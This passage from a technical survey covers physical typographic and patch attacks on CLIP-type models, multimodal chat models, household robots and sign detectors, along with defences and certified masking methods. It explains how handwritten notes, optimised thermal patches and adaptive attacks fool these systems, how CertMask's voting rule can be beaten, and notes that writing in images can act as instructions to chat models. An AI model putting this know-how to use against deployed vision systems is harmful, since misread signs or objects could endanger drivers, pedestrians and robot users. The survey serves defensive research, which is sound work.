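*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is a larger physical test, with 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase handwritten on it. Nine people took the photographs with different phones, indoors and outdoors, in varied light. They cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including some relevant to driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

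The researchers then made two edited copies of each photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note, and in the other, they replaced it with the same word in a standard typeface. The painted-over copy is a good control because the note is still there, so any difference must come from the writing.

The study tested 99 CLIP-type models. For each photograph, a model chose between only two labels, the object and the written word. Accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower with a handwritten word than with a blank note, and about 36 points lower with a typed word than with a blank note.

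| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, RN50x4 | 98.2% | 32.9% | 26.4% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B-16, trained on LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B-16-SigLIP | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

RN50x4 is the version that OpenAI used for its 2021 experiments. Guessing would be right half the time, but the model's accuracy was 32.9%, which means it labeled about two-thirds of the photographs with the written word.

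The average understates how vulnerable a capable model is. Thirteen of the 99 models, all trained on relatively little data, stayed within two points of their blank-note accuracy under attack. They also made more mistakes than the others on blank notes, and may never have learned to read. The other 86 lost about 30 points on average. However, the two-label test favours the attacker because the written word is always one of the options.

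Training data made a large difference. One network correctly classified 88.7% of the photographs with handwritten notes when it was trained on unfiltered image-text pairs, but only 71.2% when an OpenAI CLIP model had selected pairs with similar image and text vectors. This fits the caption explanation, because such a filter probably favours pictures that contain words from their captions. Larger notes reduced accuracy more, while model size had no clear effect.

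The typed copies allow a rough comparison with Kurakin's printed images. Among models that were over 90% accurate on blank notes, typed words fooled the average model in about 495 photographs, and handwritten words also fooled it in 341 of these. Handwriting failed in the other 31%, while between 12.5% and 72.2% of Kurakin's strongest perturbations failed when printed. Untidy handwriting may explain some of the failures, so a printed label might work better.

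### Chat models that name an object

Multimodal chat models often process images with a CLIP-type network and pass its output to a language model. Westerhoff and colleagues gave twelve such models photographs and asked which of the same two things each photograph showed. The table gives results for eight of the models.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
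| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models get their image information from ViT-L-14-336, which on its own classified only 33.9% of the handwritten photographs correctly. Its output must therefore still contain enough information to identify most of the objects, and the larger language model uses that information better. Replacing the image network is less promising. When Westerhoff and colleagues trained a small LLaVA model with a network that resisted written words much better on its own, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.5% on the handwritten photographs and also fell on the blank notes. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks"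 to the question made hardly any difference.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well resist a simple note better, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *QuISE* (August 2026), a defence for chat models, points out that writing in an image can also act as an instruction, which a classifier could not follow. It also describes SceneTAP, a 2025 attack that plans the wording and position of its text to suit the scene.

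### A sticker in a simulated home

Iranmanesh and Liu tested written labels as an attack on a household robot that looks for an object, picks it up and carries it elsewhere. A detector draws boxes around objects, and CLIP compares each crop with the name of the target object. If the similarity is above a threshold, CLIP's label replaces the detector's. The attacker leaves a sticker with the target's name elsewhere in the home.

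The robot often failed even without an attack, so the researchers counted only the 59 of the 1,199 episodes in which they could attribute a failure to the sticker. The attack succeeded in 40 of these (67.8%), and in some of them the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. The robot stores each label in a three-dimensional map, so a single error persists after the sticker is out of view, much as some cars keep a false road sign in memory.

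Iranmanesh and Liu ran the whole experiment in a simulator. They added the CLIP step themselves because they did not expect writing to affect the original detector. The result applies to robots that label crops with an image-text model, and shows that such a classifier can be fooled even when a detector chooses the crop.

### Optimised patches

Few researchers have tested optimised patches on image-text models with a real camera. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) did so in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, using thermal images and CLIP models that they had retrained for infrared. Their patch is a grid of curved lines that a person wears between two layers of clothing. The patch material stays at 24°C and looks dark to the camera.

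Their main loss uses neither a label nor a caption. It measures how far the patch moves an image's vector away from those of ordinary pictures of people:

r = |(I − UUᵀ)(z′ − μ)|²

Here z′ is the vector of the patched image, μ is the average vector for unpatched people, and the columns of U are the main directions in which the vectors for unpatched people vary, for example because of pose or distance. The factor I − UUᵀ removes movement in these directions. Suppose the vectors have two entries and ordinary pictures of people differ only in the first. If the patch moves a vector from the average by (3, 2), only the 2 counts, so r is 2² = 4. The attack searches for the pattern that maximizes r, and its objective also includes smaller terms that disturb how the pictures relate to each other and keep the patch compact. The attack needs the model's image vectors but not its gradient.

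This attack also applies methods from attacks on detectors to a classifier, a transfer that the older surveys did not record for thermal images. The cold material comes from attacks on thermal person detectors, and the thin-plate splines that simulate bending cloth first appeared in attacks on ordinary person detectors. EOT came from attacks on classifiers. The model must choose one of 80 labels, so the attack succeeds only if another label scores higher than "person".

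On stored images, the patch fooled OpenAI's CLIP 94.3% of the time. Three older patterns for thermal detectors, adapted to the same task, succeeded only 19% to 23% of the time, so a cold shape on a person's body is not enough by itself. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to their loss function, but they say they used the same loss function for the older patterns, which would make the shape of the pattern the likelier reason.

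In the physical test, the patch succeeded in 70.8% of frames indoors, at 6.2 to 11.0 metres, and in 74.0% outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 metres. The frames came from videos of about 80 to 90 seconds per scene. OpenAI's CLIP was also the most vulnerable of the four models in the digital test. Patches computed for the other three fooled them 34% to 62% of the time.

The same kind of patch affected chat models, though Hu and colleagues measured this only on stored images. LLaVA-1.6's score for correct answers about the images, graded by a GPT-5 model, fell from 71.4% to 55.2%.

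### What each attack needs

Like the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues, a handwritten word works beside many different objects, but the attacker needs only a pen and a guess at the classifier's labels. An optimised patch has to be computed on a model, and its success on other models varies. A patch that Hu and colleagues computed on OpenAI's CLIP succeeded 14.5%, 51.2% and 14.0% of the time on the other three models. Handwriting that was not adapted to any model lowered the accuracy of 86 of the 99 models in SCAM by at least six percentage points.

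Accurate colours hardly matter for writing, as long as the ink contrasts with the paper, but many optimised patches are more sensitive to colour errors. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes a patch for chat models that control cars, computed on three CLIP models as substitutes for the chat models. It covers about 1% of the picture and changes each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. This change is smaller than the average error from printing and scanning in Sharif's tests, so the patch could easily lose much of its effect when printed.

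Distance limits both attacks. Suppose a model needs five pixels across each letter, and someone writes "iPod" 6 cm wide. Each letter is then about 1.5 cm wide, so a pixel can cover at most 3 mm. A picture 224 pixels wide, a common input size for CLIP, could cover at most about 67 cm of the scene's width. A close crop would help the attacker because it keeps the letters large.

Some attacks combine the two approaches. Iranmanesh and Liu describe CHAI, an attack that optimises both the words on a sign and the sign's appearance. They report that it succeeded more than 87% of the time in real-world tests on robots controlled by chat models.

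### Switching off the heads that read

Since a few attention heads carry most of the written information, a defender can switch them off without retraining CLIP. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, published the newest version of this defence in November 2026. They add text to ordinary images and measure how strongly the tiles with text and the remaining tiles activate the features in each head:

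score = text ÷ (text + rest)

A head scores 0.75 if the average effect is 0.6 per text tile and 0.2 per other tile. The defence sets the attention on all tiles to zero in heads that score well above their layer's average, so these heads no longer copy anything from the image into the summary vector.

The table averages results over five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that adds a learned word to each caption. The last three columns give results on collections of 1,000, 180 and 110 photographs of objects with handwritten notes.

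| Defence | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

On the largest collection, the defence raises accuracy by 15.7 points, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 0.4 points. Its lead over Dyslexify is less certain. Hufe's group, using more data, reported that Dyslexify reached 68.5% on RTA-100, which is below the new method, and 72.2% on PAINT, which is slightly above it. Liu and colleagues also tried switching off a head only when its output was unusually strong. This reduced the loss on ordinary images to 0.3 points but also lowered accuracy on RTA-100 to 69.4%.

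Dyslexify's main drawback is that it makes the model worse at reading, which accuracy on ordinary images does not measure. When Hufe and colleagues tested word recognition, accuracy fell by between 8 and 30 points, with one model dropping from 65.8% to 35.5%. This loss would matter for a model that has to tell a 30 sign from an 80 sign, though probably not for one that sorts fruit.

A simpler defence finds any text in a picture and blurs it before CLIP processes the image. In Hufe's tests with digitally added words, blurring beat Dyslexify on all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 0.3 points. Blurring needs an extra program to search every picture for text, and handwriting at an angle may be harder to find than the typed words in this test.

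Dyslexify protects only the summary vector. Hufe and colleagues warn that chat models such as LLaVA also use the vectors of individual tiles, through which the written word can still reach the language model. However, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar method, which changes a model's image network without retraining, substantially improved several chat models' answers to questions about pictures with misleading text.

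## Defences against physical patches for classifiers and detectors

A defence against written words can look for text, but a computed patch may resemble noise, graffiti or a cartoon. Resistance to faint perturbations doesn't guarantee resistance to patches either. Suppose a classifier resists any change of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers only 2% of the picture, but if it changes each of its 3,072 values by 100 levels, each change is 25 times the limit. The classifier's resistance to faint changes then doesn't guarantee that it resists the patch, even though the patch's total change is about 307,000 levels and faint changes within the limit can add up to about 602,000 over the picture's 150,528 values.

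Cleaning up the image before the model processes it has a similar weakness. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that denoising and rescaling are less effective against patches because an attacker can change the pixels inside a patch by any amount. Blurring, for example, leaves broad areas of strong colour mostly intact.

### Two rounds of masking

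Another approach is to cover the patch without knowing where it is. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this with blank squares, called masks, and can prove for some pictures that no patch up to a chosen size will change the final label. The method works with any image classifier.

The defender first chooses the largest patch to protect against and the number of mask positions. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k positions in each direction, the step s between masks and the mask width m are

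s = (n − p + 1) ÷ k, rounded up
m = p + s − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the step is 33 pixels and the mask is 64 pixels wide. Wherever the patch is, at least one of the 36 masks covers it completely. The program then takes these steps:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the 36 masked pictures. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label and list the masks that gave a different one.
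3. Keep one of the listed masks in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second mask. If all 36 labels match the one that the first mask gave, return that label. If not, go on to the next listed mask.
4. If no listed mask passes, return the most common label from step 1.

A simple majority vote would fail because most masks leave the patch visible, so the attacker can control those votes. For example, if only one of four masks covers a sticker on a stop sign, the sticker can make the classifier misread the sign under the other three, and the wrong label would win.

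| First mask | Label with one mask | Second mask A | Second mask B | Second mask C | Second mask D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| B | speed limit | – | – | – | – |
| C | yield | stop | yield | yield | yield |
| D | speed limit | – | – | – | – |

"Speed limit" is the most common label, so the program tests masks A and C. Mask C fails because adding mask A covers the sticker and changes the label to "stop". Mask A passes, and the program returns "stop".

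The guarantee holds if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. The mask that covers the patch then always gives the right label in step 1, so the labels can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong label can't pass step 3 either, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the right label. The program never reaches step 4 with a wrong label, because the right one would already have passed step 3.

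Suppose that masks A and B together hide the word "STOP", so that the classifier labels even the clean sign "yield" under that pair. Mask A then fails step 3, and the program returns "speed limit". The defence therefore cannot guarantee a correct label for this picture, although many stickers might still fail to fool the system.

### What the certificate covers

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet this condition. In 2021 Xiang and colleagues reported 62.1% on everyday photographs with 1,000 labels, against one square patch that covers 2% of the picture and can be placed anywhere. Accuracy on clean pictures was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. The strongest earlier method reached 26.0% certified accuracy and 54.6% clean accuracy.

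The assumed patch is small compared with those used in physical attacks. On a stop sign 75 cm wide that fills the picture, it would be a square of about 11 cm, whereas MohajerAnsari's two printed bars covered about 19% of a speed-limit sign. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide. Separate stickers are also harder to mask than a single one. On 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the picture, but 45.8% for two patches of 1% each. Masks offer no guarantee against projected light, lens stickers or a texture that covers the whole object, because no mask would hide all of the perturbation.

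Later work has made the method faster and addressed a gap in its guarantee. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCURE, a more efficient successor, and reports a clean accuracy of 81.4% and a certified accuracy of 53.4% for patches 32 pixels wide. It also notes that these certificates apply to clean test pictures, whereas a camera may deliver a picture that already contains a patch. The program could check whether the label of such a picture stays the same under every pair of masks, but if the patch has fooled the classifier, the picture always fails this check because covering the patch changes the label. The program may still recover the right label in that case, but it cannot certify it.

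MRCert uses up to four masks at once to tell pictures with one patch from pictures with none or two. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 pictures with patches 32 pixels wide. Of the attacked pictures that the undefended classifier got wrong, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 24.8%, while PatchCURE certified none. However, MRCert's certified accuracy on clean pictures was only 39.5%.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher certified accuracy, 75.5% for a 2% patch after a single round of masking, but this figure is doubtful. Its masks overlap so that exactly six cover any possible patch. If the labels for the masked pictures disagree, the program returns a label with exactly six votes, or the most common label if there is none. An attacker who knows this rule can apparently get around it. Suppose there are 100 masks, and the patch changes "stop" to "speed limit" in 93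 of the 94 pictures where it is visible. "Stop" then has seven votes, so no label has exactly six and the program returns "speed limit".

Other methods guarantee only a warning. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls this certified detection, meaning detection of an attack rather than of an object. A warning is easier to guarantee, and one such method reached 74.3% in the 2021 tests. However, an attacker can trigger the warning on purpose, which is a problem for a car with no driver to take over.

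### Training on patches and blank areas

Defenders can also prepare a classifier through patch adversarial training, in which they add computed patches to the training pictures. *IPG* (2025) describes placing the patches at random as the most common method, and uses equal numbers of clean and patched pictures to protect accuracy on clean ones. This training does not guarantee that the classifier will resist a new pattern.

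Training on images with blank areas can make masking defences much more effective. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) measured this on German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image.

| Measure | Wide CNN | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy, ordinary training | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Certified accuracy, mask-aware training | 53.5% | 60.0% |
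| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy under attack, PatchCleanser with ordinary training | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Accuracy under attack, PatchCleanser with mask-aware training | 80.9% | 85.7% |

PatchCleanser did slightly more harm than good on networks with ordinary training, because they misclassified the masked signs. Mask-aware training corrected this but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

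Accuracy under attack is higher than certified accuracy because the attacks used particular patches, computed against the undefended network. A patch made to beat the defence could lower accuracy further, but not below the certified 53.5% and 60.0% on these pictures unless it were larger than the defence is designed to handle. The researchers trained each network once, tested 2,000 of the 12,630 available pictures and used only digital patches.

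### A guarantee for detectors

PatchCleanser relies on the labels agreeing under different masks, but a detector's output should change when a mask covers an object. For example, a mask over a pedestrian should remove the pedestrian's box. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and Xiang, 2025) is a step towards defending detectors. It protects classifiers that can give a picture several labels, by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applying a defence such as PatchCleanser to each one. This can guarantee that a picture contains a pedestrian, but not where the pedestrian is.

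Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, gave up agreement between masks and protected only against missed objects:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, blank out one side and then the other, which gives 120 masked pictures.
2. Run the detector on the original picture and on all the masked ones.
3. Discard a box from a masked picture if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box with the same label from the original.
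4. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap, and report them together with all the boxes from the original.

Any line that doesn't cross the patch leaves one side of the picture free of it, so the defender doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape. If the detector finds part of the object on that side, the attacker cannot remove the resulting box. However, the attacker may still control the boxes from the original picture and could use one of them to get the good box discarded in step 3. The guarantee allows for this. For an object with true box g and a box b from a patch-free masked picture, the final output always includes a box that covers more than the following share of the object:

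(0.6 × area of b − area of b outside g) ÷ area of g

Suppose a stop sign has an area of 10,000 pixels, and the detector's box covers 6,000 of them when the right side of the picture is blanked out. The guaranteed share is 0.6 × 6,000 ÷ 10,000, or 36%. To get this box discarded, an attacker's box must cover more than 36% of the sign and have the right label.

In the main tests, any share above zero counted as a success. The table gives certified recall, the share of objects with this guarantee, for a patch covering 1% of the picture. Without an attack, the detector found 80% of the objects. DetectorGuard, an earlier method, raises an alarm but doesn't guarantee the label.

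| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker, any label | ObjectSeeker, right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 61.9% | 58.9% |
| Close to the object | 25.1% | 49.8% | 46.7% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 21.5% | 18.0% |

On clean pictures, average precision fell only slightly, from 94.3% to 92.9%, when the method also guaranteed the label. But the guarantee covers the fewest objects when the pattern is on the object, which is where most physical attacks put it. These figures date from 2022. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are still the only two certified methods among the 11 defences in Zheng's 2025 benchmark.

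The guarantee for detectors is much weaker than the one for classifiers. PatchCleanser guarantees the correct label for the whole picture, while ObjectSeeker guarantees only that some correctly labelled box will overlap the object, even if only by a sliver. ObjectSeeker also doesn't defend against creation attacks, because it keeps every box detected in the original picture, including a false stop sign. This is a serious gap for cars that remember signs, since one false detection may be enough to mislead them.

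### Checking the scene

A detector processes an object's surroundings as well as the object, so a defence can check whether a label fits the scene. Li, Zhu and colleagues built such a check for Faster R-CNN in *Connecting the Dots* (2020). For each proposed region, it examines other regions on the same object, other objects, the background and the whole scene. It uses a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, for each label. Each autoencoder learns which surroundings are normal for its label.

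If stickers cause a stop sign to be classified as a speed-limit sign, the defence sends that region of the image to the autoencoder for speed-limit signs. Stop signs often stand near zebra crossings and street names, which are less common around speed-limit signs, so the autoencoder reconstructs the region poorly. The defence issues a warning when the reconstruction error is large.

The table shows the share of 1,000 altered stop signs that the program caught at different false-alarm rates. Faster R-CNN had misread all of these signs. Feature squeezing is a defence that checks whether an image's label stays the same after the image is smoothed and its number of colours is reduced.

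| False alarms among unaltered regions | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context check | 54% | 74% | 89% |
| Region's own features only | 33% | 64% | 83% |
| Feature squeezing | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Checking context clearly helps, but even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per region may be too high for a car. If a picture contains 100 unaltered regions and their errors are independent, about one such picture in ten would trigger a false alarm. The check also doesn't supply the right label.

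A classifier that receives a close crop can't make this comparison, because the crop removes the crossing and the other signs. Another program would have to give it information about the rest of the scene.

The researchers added the stickers digitally and assumed the attacker knew Faster R-CNN, but they did not design stickers to also fool the context check. An attacker could choose a wrong label that suits the place, such as "yield" at a junction, which would probably be harder to catch.

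### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack treats the defence as part of the model. The attacker runs each candidate patch through the defence and the classifier or detector, then backpropagates through both to improve the patch. If a step in the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation, as Sharif's group did for the Viola-Jones detector.

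LGS, a 2019 defence, assumes that patches contain unusually abrupt changes between pixels, so it finds such areas and smooths them. An attacker can respond with a smoother patch, which the total variation penalty already encourages. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2023 as evidence that uncertified defences of this generation, including LGS, are vulnerable.

Even so, LGS looks strong in tests where the attack isn't adapted to it. Zheng and colleagues tested nine uncertified defences on 11 detectors, using patches computed against the detectors alone. The average precision for people was 30.7% without a defence, 71.6% with LGS and 76.5% with NutNet, the best of the nine. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that don't look like ordinary pictures.

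Zheng and colleagues found that attacks adapted to the defences could "substantially bypass" them. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, as did those based on properties common to all patches. Randomness makes attacks harder, but attackers can already use EOT to average over random conditions.

A certified defence does not need to be tested against adaptive attacks, because its certificate covers every pattern within the assumed limits. An attacker has to exceed those limits, for example with a larger patch or more stickers than the defender allowed for.

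Zheng's group also photographed 30 printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and in five levels of light. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, and better in brighter light. The patches became less effective with distance, so a defence's high score at long range may be due mostly to the weaker attack.
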